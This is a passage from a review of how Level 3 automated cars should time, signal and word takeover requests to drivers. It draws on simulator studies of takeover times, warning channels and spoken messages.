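Warning earlier stops helping at some point. If the car issues its request 30 seconds before an exit, which at 130 km/h is 1.1 kilometres away, the driver looks up and sees an ordinary road. They may take over at once and drive by hand for longer than necessary, or wait and look up every few seconds to check whether anything has changed, which interrupts their reading without giving them a steady view of the traffic. Huang and Pitts, whom the review cites, warn that drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

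Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the relation between time budget and outcome is an inverted U, and they leave the curve for others to measure. On this curve, outcomes improve as the budget grows past the driver's takeover time, peak, then decline gently. Too short a budget can cause a crash, whereas past the peak, by their account, safety stays high but efficiency and comfort suffer.

Evidence for the decline is also limited. Wan and Wu tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged ten seconds acceptable as both safe and efficient. Yin and Pan found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. A designer who is unsure should allow more time whenever the car can provide it.

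### What an average hides

Most takeover times are near the short end of the range, with a long tail of slower ones, because drivers can't react in much less than a second but can take much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time is normally distributed, has this shape.

An illustrative lognormal distribution has a median of 2.5 seconds and a sigma of 0.5, where sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Its mean is 2.8 seconds, close to the 2.72 in the meta-analysis. Its standard deviation is about half its mean, much as in Li and colleagues' group of younger readers. The share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is 1 − Φ(ln(*t* / 2.5) / 0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

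| Time since the request | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 50% |
| 4 s | 17% |
| 5 s | 8% |
| 7 s | 2% |
| 10 s | 0.3% |

About 2% of drivers need more than seven seconds, compared with only about 0.3% under a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. That 2% would rise to about 7% if the median stayed the same but the spread were wider, with a sigma of 0.7.

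A driver who responds well before the time budget runs out can still crash. In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle ten seconds away at 130 km/h, a driver who first brakes after eight seconds can barely stop even on a dry road. About 1% of this illustrative population would act that late or later, and most of them would probably crash if the car did nothing in the meantime.

Small experiments can miss the slowest drivers. If one driver in fifty takes longer than seven seconds to take over, a group of 28, as in Gold's automated conditions, has a 57% chance of including none of them. A researcher would need about 150 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

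### How much time to add

A time budget has to cover the driver's takeover time and then the braking or lane change that follows, which Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer. They calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds from ten of the studies they reviewed. A good budget therefore leaves most of its time for after the driver has started to act.

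The six-second figure is less reliable than it looks. One of the ten studies recommended 15 seconds at only 60 km/h, and without it the average buffer drops to 5.3 seconds. In eight of the eleven experiments in the review's table, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one. Their recommendations run from 5 to 15 seconds, and part of that range reflects which budgets each laboratory chose to test.

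*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an experiment on the buffer. Fifty-seven people each took over nine times in a simulator at 100 km/h, across three traffic densities and three difficulty levels of a memory task. Each time they had seven seconds to steer around a crash, and everyone avoided it. Denser traffic made them brake and steer harder and feel less safe. Harder memory tasks reduced the minimum time to collision but did not significantly change how hard people braked or steered.

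Drivers who still had five or six seconds left when they took over did best and felt the least at risk, with almost no difference between five seconds and six. But the time budget, from takeover request to conflict, was always seven seconds, so drivers with six seconds left were those who had reacted within a second. They may have done better because they had more time left or because they were more skilled, and the experiment can't separate the two. It also didn't test budgets longer than seven seconds. Answering both questions would require giving similar drivers different budgets in the same traffic.

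The participants also said they would generally have liked more than seven seconds. The researchers turned these answers into a rule: the car predicts the driver's takeover time, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The rule's average error against the drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a flat seven seconds, but the researchers tested it on the same drivers whose preferences they had used to create it.

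The rule also has a step where a driver predicted to be slower gets less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds, while one with a prediction of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A carmaker would have to smooth out this step before using the rule.

A five-second buffer is a reasonable working figure for a single lane change. Adding it to the illustrative distribution gives a budget of 7.8 seconds for the average driver, 10.7 seconds to cover 95% of drivers, and 13 seconds to cover 99%.

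### How far ahead the car must detect the problem

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 280, 390 and 470 metres in those three budgets, far more than the 150 metres that Regulation 157 requires its sensors to reach.

The shorter distance comes from braking. The United Nations regulation bases its minimum sensor ranges on a deceleration of 5 m/s². A car braking at a steady deceleration *a* from speed *v* stops in *v*² / 2*a*, which is 130 metres at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s). The car covers the remaining 20 metres in about half a second, and in that time it has to recognise the obstacle and start to brake. If it starts later, it has to brake harder than 5 m/s², which the regulation treats as an emergency manoeuvre.

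| | 60 km/h | 100 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sensor range | 46 m | 90 m | 150 m |
| Time to cover that range | 2.8 s | 3.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Stopping distance at 5 m/s² | 28 m | 77 m | 130 m |
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 167 m | 278 m | 361 m |
| Ten seconds plus a stop at 4 m/s² | 201 m | 374 m | 524 m |

Suppose a car with the minimum sensor range detects a broken-down vehicle at 150 metres and leaves the braking to the driver. An average driver acts after 2.7 seconds, by which time the car has covered 98 metres. Stopping in the remaining 52 metres would require braking at 12.6 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on a dry road. Steering around the obstacle may still be possible, but only if there is a gap in the next lane and the driver has found it.

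The car therefore has to handle a sudden obstacle itself. If it starts braking at 5 m/s² after half a second, it stops less than eight seconds after detecting the vehicle, before the ten-second minimum wait is over. Depending on how quickly the driver responds, they would take over during the braking or after the car has stopped. The request is still necessary because someone has to get the car out of a live lane, but the car must be able to avoid the crash without the driver's response.

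On a wet road the car may not be able to brake at 5 m/s². The regulation requires it to lower its maximum speed to suit its actual sensor range and braking ability. A carmaker can also fit longer-range sensors. A sensor that reliably detected a stopped vehicle at 361 metres could give the driver ten seconds before the car reached it, and the car could start slowing gently while it waited for the driver to respond.

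Warning early enough is easier when the exit is planned. At 130 km/h, the regulation's wait and automatic stop require 524 metres. The car would travel that distance in 14.5 seconds at full speed, slightly longer than the 13 seconds that are enough for 99% of drivers in the illustration.

The minimum can still feel rushed. A driver who takes over after nine seconds has about 200 metres, or 5.5 seconds, left to read the signs, find a gap and reach the exit lane. To allow for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, and then for the automatic stop, the car would have to make the request about 1.1 kilometres before the exit. It can ask that early, but a quiet notice before the request may work better.

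### Predicting takeover time

If a car could predict how long its driver would need to take over, it could time each request accordingly. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveys 143 papers and divides the prediction methods into statistical models, machine learning and cognitive architectures.

Statistical models use an equation to relate takeover time to factors such as traffic, side task and time budget, which makes them easy to inspect. Some early models explained only 18% to 40% of the variation in takeover time. A more flexible recent model was off by 0.72 seconds on average when tested on new data.

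Machine-learning models can use larger sets of measurements, including gaze, heart rate, posture and traffic. One model that tracks how these change over time predicted takeover time with an average error of 0.91 seconds. Another, which combines images with numerical data, had an average error of 1.25 seconds. DeepTake, which sorts drivers into three classes of takeover time, was correct 93% of the time.

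Cognitive architectures simulate the driver's mental steps between hearing the signal and moving the hands, which helps a designer see which step is slow. One such model had a typical error of 0.5 seconds, but these models often leave out differences between people.

The smallest average error that Wu and colleagues list is 0.15 seconds, for a model built with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Ayoub and colleagues also used XGBoost, on the meta-analysis data, to predict the average takeover time of a group in an experimental condition. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, so a model can predict group averages accurately and still be badly wrong about one driver. Models tested on individuals whose data were not used to build them are better guides for a car.

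Even those results may not carry over to real roads. Most of the data come from simulators, where drivers know that a crash cannot hurt them. Wu and colleagues add that many studies recruit whoever is easily available and include few older or disabled people. *Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a model's accuracy fell sharply outside the conditions it had learned from. A Level 3 car would meet unfamiliar drivers, side tasks and weather all the time.

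Average error is also the wrong test for choosing how early to warn. A model trained to minimise average error tends to predict times near the middle, so it will usually underestimate how long the slowest drivers take. DeepTake's overall accuracy of 93% does not show how often it classes a slow driver as quick. That mistake could give too little time to a driver who needs more, while the opposite mistake usually just interrupts a driver's reading a few seconds early. Carmakers should ask for the two error rates separately.

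Mostafavi and colleagues propose a method that needs no general model. The car stores past takeovers, finds those most like the present situation, and reuses the time budget from the one that went best. If the result falls below a set standard, the car adjusts the stored budget. A designer can trace every decision to a past case, which is an advantage over a large neural network. They have not yet validated the method, and its fallback is a problem. When no past case is similar enough, the car uses four seconds, a figure they take from Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. In that regulation, four seconds is the deadline for escalating the signal, and the car has to wait at least ten seconds for the driver. In the illustrative distribution, 17% of drivers would not have acted after four seconds.

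For now a carmaker can use prediction to give a driver more time to take over, but should not rely on it to give less. Prediction can also change the time of a request only when the car has time to spare, and Liang and colleagues accordingly intend their rule for situations that are not urgent. If an obstacle appears at 150 metres, the car has to issue the request at once, however good the prediction. For a motorway exit, a prediction error of one second amounts to 36 metres of road, which the car can cover by issuing every request a little earlier. Prediction is most useful between these cases, when the car identifies a problem several hundred metres ahead and can vary the timing of the request by only a few seconds.

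## Choosing between sight, sound and touch

A timely takeover request still fails if the driver doesn't notice it. Regulation 157 requires a visual signal from the start, together with sound or touch, and touch by the fourth second. Carmakers decide which senses, or channels, to rely on within those limits. The decision is hard because a Level 3 driver may be reading, listening to a podcast or typing a message, and each of these leaves different senses free.

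### How side tasks compete with signals

Designers often start from multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed to predict how well people can do two things at once. According to the theory, people have several partly separate pools of mental capacity, and two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Rice University, describes how the theory divides these pools. Perceiving and thinking use different capacity from responding, and words use different capacity from spatial layouts. Each sense also has its own capacity, and within vision, the sharp central sight used for reading is separate from the wide, blurry sight that takes in a whole scene.

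Using two different senses does not rule out interference. Someone who reads a book while listening to the radio news does both badly, because both tasks need language. For common side tasks in a car, the theory implies roughly this:

| Side task | What it occupies | Signals the driver may miss | Signals that should get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a book | Central vision, language, the hands holding the book | A symbol on the instrument panel | A tone, seat vibration, a change of light across the cabin |
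| Listening to an audiobook | Hearing, language | A quiet tone, the words of a spoken request | Seat vibration, a symbol if the driver is looking ahead |
| Typing a message | Central vision, language, both hands | A symbol, vibration in the steering wheel | A tone, seat vibration |
| Watching a film | Central vision, hearing, language | A symbol, a quiet tone, speech | Seat vibration |

The theory also implies that better signals cannot eliminate every delay. A driver who is typing may feel the seat vibrate immediately but still need a second or two to put the phone down.

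Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled 51 experiments and found that side tasks made takeovers worse, particularly when they needed the same resources as driving, as the theory predicts. There is weaker evidence that a side task also interferes with signals that use the same sense. Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021), in *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*, reviewed 25 simulator studies, two of which tested whether signals worked better when they used a sense that the side task left free. Neither found a significant gain in takeover time, although one had 101 participants, who read, made calls or watched videos. A strong enough tone probably interrupts a phone call as well as it interrupts reading. The theory therefore predicts reasonably well which signals a driver might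 miss, but it predicts poorly how fast the driver will respond to a signal they notice.

### Lights and symbols

A visual signal can carry a lot of information, and it stays in place so the driver can read it when ready. But the driver has to be looking towards it.

Yun and Yang (2020), in *Multimodal warning design for take-over request in conditionally automated driving*, measured how serious that weakness is. In a simulator at Kookmin University in Seoul, drivers aged 22 to 33 typed on a phone, watched videos, read cartoons or played a tablet game while the car drove at 100 km/h. The car requested a takeover six seconds before it would have hit a broken-down vehicle, using a flashing red symbol projected ahead of the driver, a beep, seat vibration or a combination of these. Each driver experienced all seven possible warnings in random order. The researchers recruited 41 people, but the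 statistics they report match a sample of 28.

| Signal | Reaction time | Time to lane change | Steering reversals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 19.93 s | 42.36 s | 0.20 |
| Beep | 2.20 s | 7.76 s | 0.92 |
| Vibration | 2.11 s | 8.13 s | 1.01 |
| Symbol and beep | 2.32 s | 8.00 s | 0.81 |
| Beep and vibration | 2.21 s | 7.12 s | 0.94 |
| Symbol and vibration | 1.73 s | 7.42 s | 1.09 |
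| All three | 1.75 s | 7.19 s | 1.14 |

The 20-second average for the symbol includes drivers who failed to respond in time and took over only later, when the experimenter told them to, so it is not really a takeover time. Given this average and its standard deviation of 8 seconds, at least three-quarters of the drivers must have taken longer than the six seconds available. On a real road, their safety would have depended on the car's own braking.

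Visual signals alone also did worst in other experiments in Kim and colleagues' review, though by very different margins. Adding sound cut the time people took to get their hands on the wheel from 6.19 to 2.29 seconds in one study, and the time to a control action from 9.46 to 3.84 seconds in another. In two more, the visual signal was slower than the beep by less than a second. Display size and the driver's posture probably explain much of the variation.

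A light in the driver's peripheral vision might work better than a small symbol. Borojeni and colleagues tested a strip of lights on the steering wheel, combined with a sound. Their 21 participants steered sooner when the light moved in the direction they should steer than when it stayed still.

Visual signals annoy people less than sound does, but they can delay the driver's response. In two of the reviewed studies, people took longer to act when a visual signal was added to a sound than when they got the sound alone (4.61 seconds compared with 3.24 in one study). Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra information takes time to process, though drivers may also use that time to understand the road. A practical design keeps the symbol simple and relies on sound or touch to get the driver's attention.

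### Tones and speech

Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking. *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 96 papers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, compiles 17 existing guidelines for alerting drivers. One is to use sound as the basic way to get their attention, especially when the situation is urgent.

Wang, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles*, tested takeover requests with and without a recorded voice. Thirty people watched a television series on a phone while a simulated car drove through a city at 50 km/h. The car requested a takeover four times, each time seven seconds before a hazard such as a pedestrian or a blocked lane. Each request used at least two of three signals: a red pop-up on the dashboard, the voice and a vibrating seat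 cushion. When the request used only the pop-up and vibration, 8 of 28 takeovers failed, compared with 5 of 86 when it included the voice. Drivers started to react after 2.8 seconds without the voice and after 1.0 to 1.5 seconds with it.

This result doesn't fit the theory well. A film occupies the eyes and ears, so the vibration should have been the signal that got through, and in Yun and Yang's experiment a symbol with vibration was as fast as any other signal they tested. The difference in hardware probably explains the conflict. Yun and Yang used sharp pulses from nine motors in the seat, while Wang and colleagues used a massage cushion that vibrated continuously for three seconds, a sensation that people associate with relaxing. Experiments like these compare particular signals, so a finding that sound works better than touch may not hold for a different seat or beep. In their review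 *Devil in the details*, Jansen, Tinga and colleagues (2022) found that no design predominates and that researchers often leave out details of the signals they tested, which makes such conflicts hard to resolve.

Speech can name the hazard, which a tone can do only if the driver has learned a code, but speech is slow. The voice in Wang and colleagues' experiment asked drivers to take over immediately, at three Chinese characters per second, so the sentence probably lasted about two seconds. Most drivers who heard it had already begun to react by then, so for them the voice worked mainly as an alarm. Speeding up the speech is a poor remedy. In *Multimodal Displays for Take-over in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2019), researchers added sounds to a text message for people who were playing a game. Short tones and normal speech did best, and heavily sped-up speech did worst.

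Drivers understand a familiar tone faster than a sentence, but they have to remember what it means. Wu and colleagues warn that having many different tones in a car overloads that memory. Drivers may hear the takeover request tone least often, so it should sound unlike anything else in the car.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Multi-modal Takeover Request on Distracted Drivers' Takeover Performance*, point out that the usual design on the market, a symbol on the instrument panel plus a sound, is easy to miss when another sound competes with it. The car can mute its own speakers, but it may have no control over the driver's headphones. Drivers with hearing loss, the subject of *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), need a signal other than sound even in a quiet car.

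### Vibration in the seat, wheel or belt

Vibration works whether or not the driver is looking or listening, provided that the driver's body touches the part that vibrates. This nearly rules out the steering wheel at Level 3, since the driver's hands are usually off it. The seat is the usual choice, and motors in both the base and the backrest can reach a driver who is leaning forward over a laptop. The belt is a sensible second choice because Regulation 157 already requires the car to issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles it.

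*Take-over again* (Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2017) compared sound, seat vibration and the two together. Twenty-four students and employees of the Technical University of Munich did a visual search task while a simulated car drove at 120 km/h. Each comparison had usable data from 21 of them. In each of three sessions, the car approached six stationary cars in its lane and requested a takeover seven seconds before reaching each one.

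People took 1.83 seconds to move the wheel after a sound, 1.92 after a vibration and 1.67 after both. Only the difference between the combined signal and vibration alone was statistically significant. Everyone avoided the stationary cars.

The drivers also rated the signals on a scale from −2 to +2. They found the combined signal the most useful, at 1.38, against 1.04 for sound and 0.95 for vibration. But they rated vibration highest for pleasantness and similar qualities, at 0.78, followed by the combined signal at 0.42 and sound at 0.04. Pandey cites older work on collision and lane-departure warnings that also found vibration less annoying than sound.

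People probably dislike sound less than the ratings suggest. Petermeijer and colleagues measured their beeps at 105 decibels with a phone app, but the American guidance that Yun and Yang followed sets a maximum of 90. A quieter tone might have annoyed people much less.

Touch can carry only simple messages unless the driver has had training. Pandey tested how much training helps, using two small vibrating devices strapped to the upper arm. In the first phase, 14 students spent ten minutes learning seven vibration patterns and then had to name each one while playing the phone game Fruit Ninja. With the better device, they named the five clearest patterns correctly about 86% of the time.

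In the second phase, 136 people played the game in a simulated Level 4 car. Some of them felt the five vibration patterns, which warned of an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road or a closed road. They answered more questions about the road correctly and looked up less often than people without the vibrations, and they played the game equally well.

None of these patterns asked the driver to take over, and Pandey designed them to be unobtrusive. They therefore support using vibration to keep a driver informed before a takeover request, but they do not show that a driver could decode a vibration during one. Someone in a rented car who had not learned the patterns would feel only a buzz on the arm.

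Smell is another possible channel, and *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) pairs it with sound.

### Vibration that points left or right

A seat that vibrates on one side may show the driver which way to steer. Petermeijer and colleagues tested this without explaining the signal to participants. A third of the takeover requests came from the left, a third from the right and a third from both sides. Drivers passed the stationary car on the left in 340 of 376 takeovers, whichever side the signal came from, and most had not noticed that it had a direction. German law forbids overtaking on the right on motorways, and the habit of passing on the left influenced drivers much more than the vibration did.

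A buzz on the left could plausibly mean "steer left" or "danger on the left". In abstract laboratory tasks, people respond faster when they move towards a signal. In realistic driving scenes, where they can see the hazard before they act, several studies found that they responded faster when they steered away from the signal. Straughn and colleagues, whom Pandey cites, found that early warnings worked best on the side drivers should steer away from, and late warnings on the side they should steer towards. Designers cannot expect drivers to guess which meaning applies.

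Training helps. In a later experiment by Petermeijer's group, people who had learned what the vibrations meant chose the correct side 80% to 90% of the time. That is still too low for an emergency instruction, because 10% to 20% of drivers would steer the wrong way, possibly into another car.

Vibration is more promising for showing drivers where other vehicles are. In a study of 26 people reviewed by Kim and colleagues, Telpaz and colleagues used seat vibrations to indicate the direction of approaching vehicles. Drivers checked their mirrors more after the takeover request and changed lanes sooner. A driver who misreads such a signal looks in the wrong mirror first, which is much less dangerous than steering the wrong way.

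### Does another channel make the takeover safer?

Drivers usually react sooner to a signal that uses several senses. It is less clear that they then drive better. The experiments that allow a comparison found the following:

| Experiment | Change to the request | First reaction | Driving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petermeijer and colleagues | Sound added to vibration | 0.25 s sooner | No clear change in the timing of braking or lane changes |
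| Yun and Yang, broken-down vehicle | Vibration added to symbol and beep | 0.57 s sooner | Lane change 0.8 s sooner, 40% more steering reversals |
| Yun and Yang, motorway exit | Vibration added to symbol and beep | 0.27 s sooner | Lane change 0.6 s later |
| Wang and colleagues | Vibration added to pop-up and voice | 0.44 s sooner, possibly by chance | No clear change in the smallest time to collision |

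Drivers who turn the wheel back and forth more often are usually controlling the car less smoothly. Yun and Yang concluded that the three-way signal gave the best results overall but could impose a high workload, and that the symbol with the beep gave the best vehicle control. Wang and colleagues suggest that vibration made their drivers brake harder, but their published braking statistics contradict each other.

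These experiments could easily have missed a real effect on takeover quality, because each analysis included only 21 to 30 people and steering varies a lot. In Petermeijer's experiment and in Yun and Yang's, the lanes beside the car were also empty, so a driver who swerved without checking the mirror could not hit another car. An experiment with traffic in the next lane would be a fairer test, and it might show that extra channels are better or worse than these results suggest.

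Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review of 25 studies. Sound reliably shortens takeover time compared with a visual signal alone, but combining all three channels does not always give the fastest response. Differences between channels shrink in the later stages of a takeover and when drivers have more time. Kim and colleagues add that a somewhat slower takeover can be safer if the driver spends the extra time understanding the road.

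Combined signals can also interfere with each other. Petermeijer and colleagues cite a simulator study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. Drivers in that study braked 0.4 seconds later when seat vibration and a brake pulse accompanied a symbol and a sound than when they received only the symbol and sound. If signals start at different moments or seem to mean different things, people may perceive several events instead of one. Hong and Yang (2022) combined four signals in *Effect of multimodal takeover request issued through A-pillar LED light* and likewise conclude that designers have to consider how signals interact as well as what each one does.

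The best argument for a second channel besides the symbol is that it prevents missed requests. If a driver missed the tone one time in 20 and the vibration one time in 20, and the misses were unrelated, the driver would miss both one time in 400. Real misses are partly related, since someone who is dozing may miss everything, so the true gain is smaller. It still matters more than cutting a quarter of a second from the average response time, because a driver who notices nothing uses up the whole time budget. No experiment covered here was large enough to measure such rare misses. Wang and colleagues' drivers failed once in 29 takeovers with all three channels and twice in 28 with the pop-up and voice, a difference that chance could easily produce.

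### How urgent the signal should sound

Designers can make a signal more urgent without changing its channel. The American guidance that Yun and Yang summarise is specific:

| Signal | Recommended setting |
|---|---|
| Tone | At least two pitches, one of them between 500 and 1,500 Hz |
| Loudness | 15 to 30 decibels above the cabin noise, and below 90 |
| Symbol | Red for the most urgent cases, flashing three or four times a second for danger |
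| Seat vibration | 200 to 250 Hz, where the skin is most sensitive |

The loudness rule allows only a narrow range of volumes at motorway speed. If the cabin noise is 68 decibels, the tone should be at least 83 decibels and must stay below 90. The voice that Wang and colleagues played at 72 decibels in a simulator would be hard to hear over that noise.

Higher pitch and faster pulses also make a warning sound more urgent. Yun and Yang cite an experiment in which people reacted faster to a 1,750 Hz tone than to a 500 Hz one. Their own beep used 50-millisecond tones with 30-millisecond gaps, or 12.5 pulses a second, which is fast enough to sound almost continuous. Petermeijer and colleagues used a single pair of beeps that ended after about half a second, so a driver who missed it would not hear it again. A car on the road has to keep signalling, so the designer can vary the pulse rate over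 time. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), the car gave people 30 seconds to take over, some of them after sleeping. Its tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five.

Making a takeover request more urgent does not always help. As Kim and colleagues' review reports, Politis and colleagues varied the urgency of requests by changing their wording and vibration. Urgent requests shortened takeover time, but drivers sometimes failed to take over at all, and they drifted further sideways after takeovers. Roche and Brandenburg found that an urgent request sped up drivers who had seven seconds to take over but made no difference to those who had three, because they could already see that the situation was urgent.

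A loud, fast signal can also startle the driver into braking too soon. The sensible choice is the mildest signal that a driver who is reading will reliably notice, with a stronger one in reserve.

### False alarms

A false alarm is a request to take over when the car could have carried on safely. Even accurate sensors can produce many false alarms, because real hazards are rare. Suppose a car passes 10,000 harmless objects, such as sign gantries and vehicles parked on the hard shoulder, for every vehicle stopped in its lane. If it mistakes one harmless object in 10,000 for an obstacle, half of its takeover requests for stopped vehicles will be false. If it mistakes one in 1,000, ten out of eleven will be false.

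Mehrotra and colleagues cite studies of lane-departure and collision warnings in which some drivers found the warnings so annoying that they drove worse, and others ignored them completely. The researchers caution that irritated drivers may also switch a system off.

Ignoring a false takeover request at Level 3 is riskier than ignoring a false beep in an ordinary car, because the Level 3 car may stop in a lane of moving traffic if nobody responds. Drivers who have learned to expect false requests may also respond more slowly to a real one, leaving them less time to take over.

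False alarms also limit how early the car can warn. A longer-range sensor gives the driver more time, but the car has less evidence about a distant object than about a near one. The maker largely decides how sure the car must be before it counts something as detected. A car that is unsure can slow down gently while it gathers more evidence. If the object turns out to be a gantry, a driver who was reading has lost a second or two of travel time but has not had to stop reading.

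### A choice of signals for the reading driver

The driver in the running example is reading a book at 130 km/h when the car detects a broken-down vehicle ten seconds away. The book occupies the driver's central vision, language and hands but leaves hearing and touch free.

The request should start with a two-pitch chime and seat pulses that begin together and keep the same rhythm, so that the driver perceives them as one event. The chime can start about 15 decibels above the cabin noise. Adding vibration from the start gained Yun and Yang's drivers 0.57 seconds, or about 20 metres of road at this speed. The vibration can also alert a driver who is wearing headphones.

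The required picture of hands and a wheel should appear at the same time, close to the driver's view of the road. The driver will probably not see it until they look up, so its purpose is to confirm what the sound and vibration meant. A short spoken message can follow the chime. Listening to it interferes with reading the book, but the driver has to stop reading anyway. The seat vibration should not direct the driver left or right.

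By the fourth second, the chime should become louder and faster and the symbol should start to flash. Because the touch signal is already running, the car needs a stronger one in reserve, such as a tug on the seat belt.

A planned motorway exit needs fewer signals at first, so the car can start with the chime and the symbol and add vibration at the fourth second. In Yun and Yang's exit scenario, drivers first reacted a quarter of a second sooner with vibration but changed lanes later. A driver with plenty of time does not need the faster reaction.

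The same design should work for a driver who is typing on a phone, although putting it away will still take time. For a driver listening to an audiobook on headphones, vibration becomes the main signal and the chime may add nothing. A car often cannot detect what the driver is doing, so urgent requests should always use both sound and vibration from the start.

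## Deciding what the request should say

Once a chime and a vibrating seat have made the reading driver look up, the driver still has to find out what is wrong. The law requires only the command to take over, so the designer chooses whether to add the reason for the request, the place of the danger and advice on what to do. Suppose the driver is in the middle lane of three and the broken-down vehicle is ahead in the same lane:

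| Content | Spoken phrase | Speaking time | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Take over." | 0.8 s | 27 m |
| Reason | "Stopped vehicle ahead." | 1.5 s | 54 m |
| Place | "Car approaching on the right." | 1.8 s | 63 m |
| Advice | "Move to the left lane." | 1.3 s | 45 m |

These are estimates for clear speech at four syllables a second. Drivers don't lose all of that time, because they can put the book away while they listen. Reading is faster, perhaps under two seconds for a line of seven words, but it takes their eyes off the road. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, observed 30 people on public roads in a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person does the work of the automation. When the takeover request came, participants looked away from the road ahead and towards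 the instrument panel.

### A plain alert against a fuller one

*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* directly tests the drawbacks of adding content to a request. Forty people with normal hearing, half of them wearing earplugs and headphones playing white noise, drove a simulator at 60 mph (97 km/h). Roadworks blocked the middle lane, and drivers had roughly four to seven seconds to brake and steer into a gap on either side. The plain alert was a red circle. A second version gave advice, with a green arrow pointing to the safer lane. A third showed where the danger was, with a picture of a car approaching from behind on one side. Seat vibrations in matching patterns replaced or accompanied each symbol.

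Drivers first reacted after 1.45 seconds to the plain alert, 1.61 seconds to the message giving advice and 1.58 seconds to the message giving a location. At 130 km/h, a car travels about five metres in the extra time. The researchers could no longer find a clear overall difference by the time drivers began to steer.

Drivers reacted quickly to the plain alert but then drove more roughly. When the symbol and vibration were combined, peak acceleration averaged 9.1 m/s² after the plain alert, 8.1 after advice on what to do and 7.6 after a request that indicated which lane was occupied. A driver who knows which lane is occupied can plan the swerve instead of correcting it halfway. The smoother driving depended on the symbol, because drivers who felt the location through vibration alone drove more roughly than those who saw it. The drivers had also practised with the signals for ten minutes.

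The plain alert's speed advantage is too small to justify leaving out everything else. The researchers do not settle whether advice or place is better. They cite two earlier experiments, with 24 and 21 drivers, that gave opposite results on which one people react to sooner, and neither difference was clear.

### What a reason adds

The early work on giving drivers reasons concerned automatic braking. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students manually drive a simulated 12-kilometre course. The car braked by itself for sudden hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out. One group heard nothing before the braking, and the other groups heard "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead" or "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

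Drivers who heard the reason for the car's action accepted the system more readily. Those who heard only about the action ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. But the combined message left drivers with the most negative feelings, which Koo and colleagues attributed to having too much to process at once. Drivers who heard only the reason kept to their lane no better or worse than those who heard nothing.

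This evidence is weaker than its influence on the discussion of "how" and "why" messages might suggest. Each group had 16 people, and only one of six driving measures, road-edge errors, differed significantly. Six independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 6% of the time. The study also did not involve takeovers. Still, the researchers offer a useful explanation, that announcing the car's action encouraged drivers to leave the driving to it. A Level 3 car may already be braking when it requests a takeover, and a voice announcing "Braking" could make the driver think that no help is needed.

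*Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation* (Forster, Naujoks and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment closest to the running example. Seventeen people read a magazine in a moving simulator while the car drove at 130 km/h. Twenty seconds before a stretch with confusing yellow lane markings, the car beeped twice and showed the problem on a display in front of the driver. Each person took two drives, and on one of them a recorded woman's voice added, in German, "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon." The sentence lasted 3.5 seconds and repeated what the display already showed.

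| Average time after the first signal | Beeps | Beeps and speech |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 1.3 s | 1.4 s |
| A hand on the wheel | 7.8 s | 5.7 s |
| Both hands free of the magazine | 9.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Automation switched off | 9.9 s | 8.3 s (difference possibly due to chance) |

Once the beeps had made drivers look up, the voice seems to have helped them work out faster that they needed to stop reading. It did not make them look up sooner. Sixteen of the 17 preferred the version with speech, and the other thought the speech might become annoying if it came too often.

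The advantage of speech appeared only among drivers who had the beeps first and the speech second. Those who heard the speech first were about as quick the next time without it. Forster and colleagues conclude that these drivers had learned what the display meant, but practice alone could also produce this pattern. If practice and speech each save about two seconds, the savings add up when speech comes second and cancel out when it comes first. Under either explanation, speech helps most when drivers do not yet know the system, and most drivers will not know it when they get a rare request. The experiment cannot show whether speech made the takeover safer, because drivers had nothing to avoid and the car would have followed the yellow markings by itself.

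How much a reason helps probably also depends on whether the driver can see the hazard. In *Enhancing safety in conditionally automated driving*, Huang, Fan and colleagues study extra visual information for hazards of varying visibility. In the Forster experiment the hazard was a set of painted lines that a driver looking up from a page could easily overlook. A sensor fault is not visible at all, so a driver who is given no reason may search the road for a danger that does not exist.

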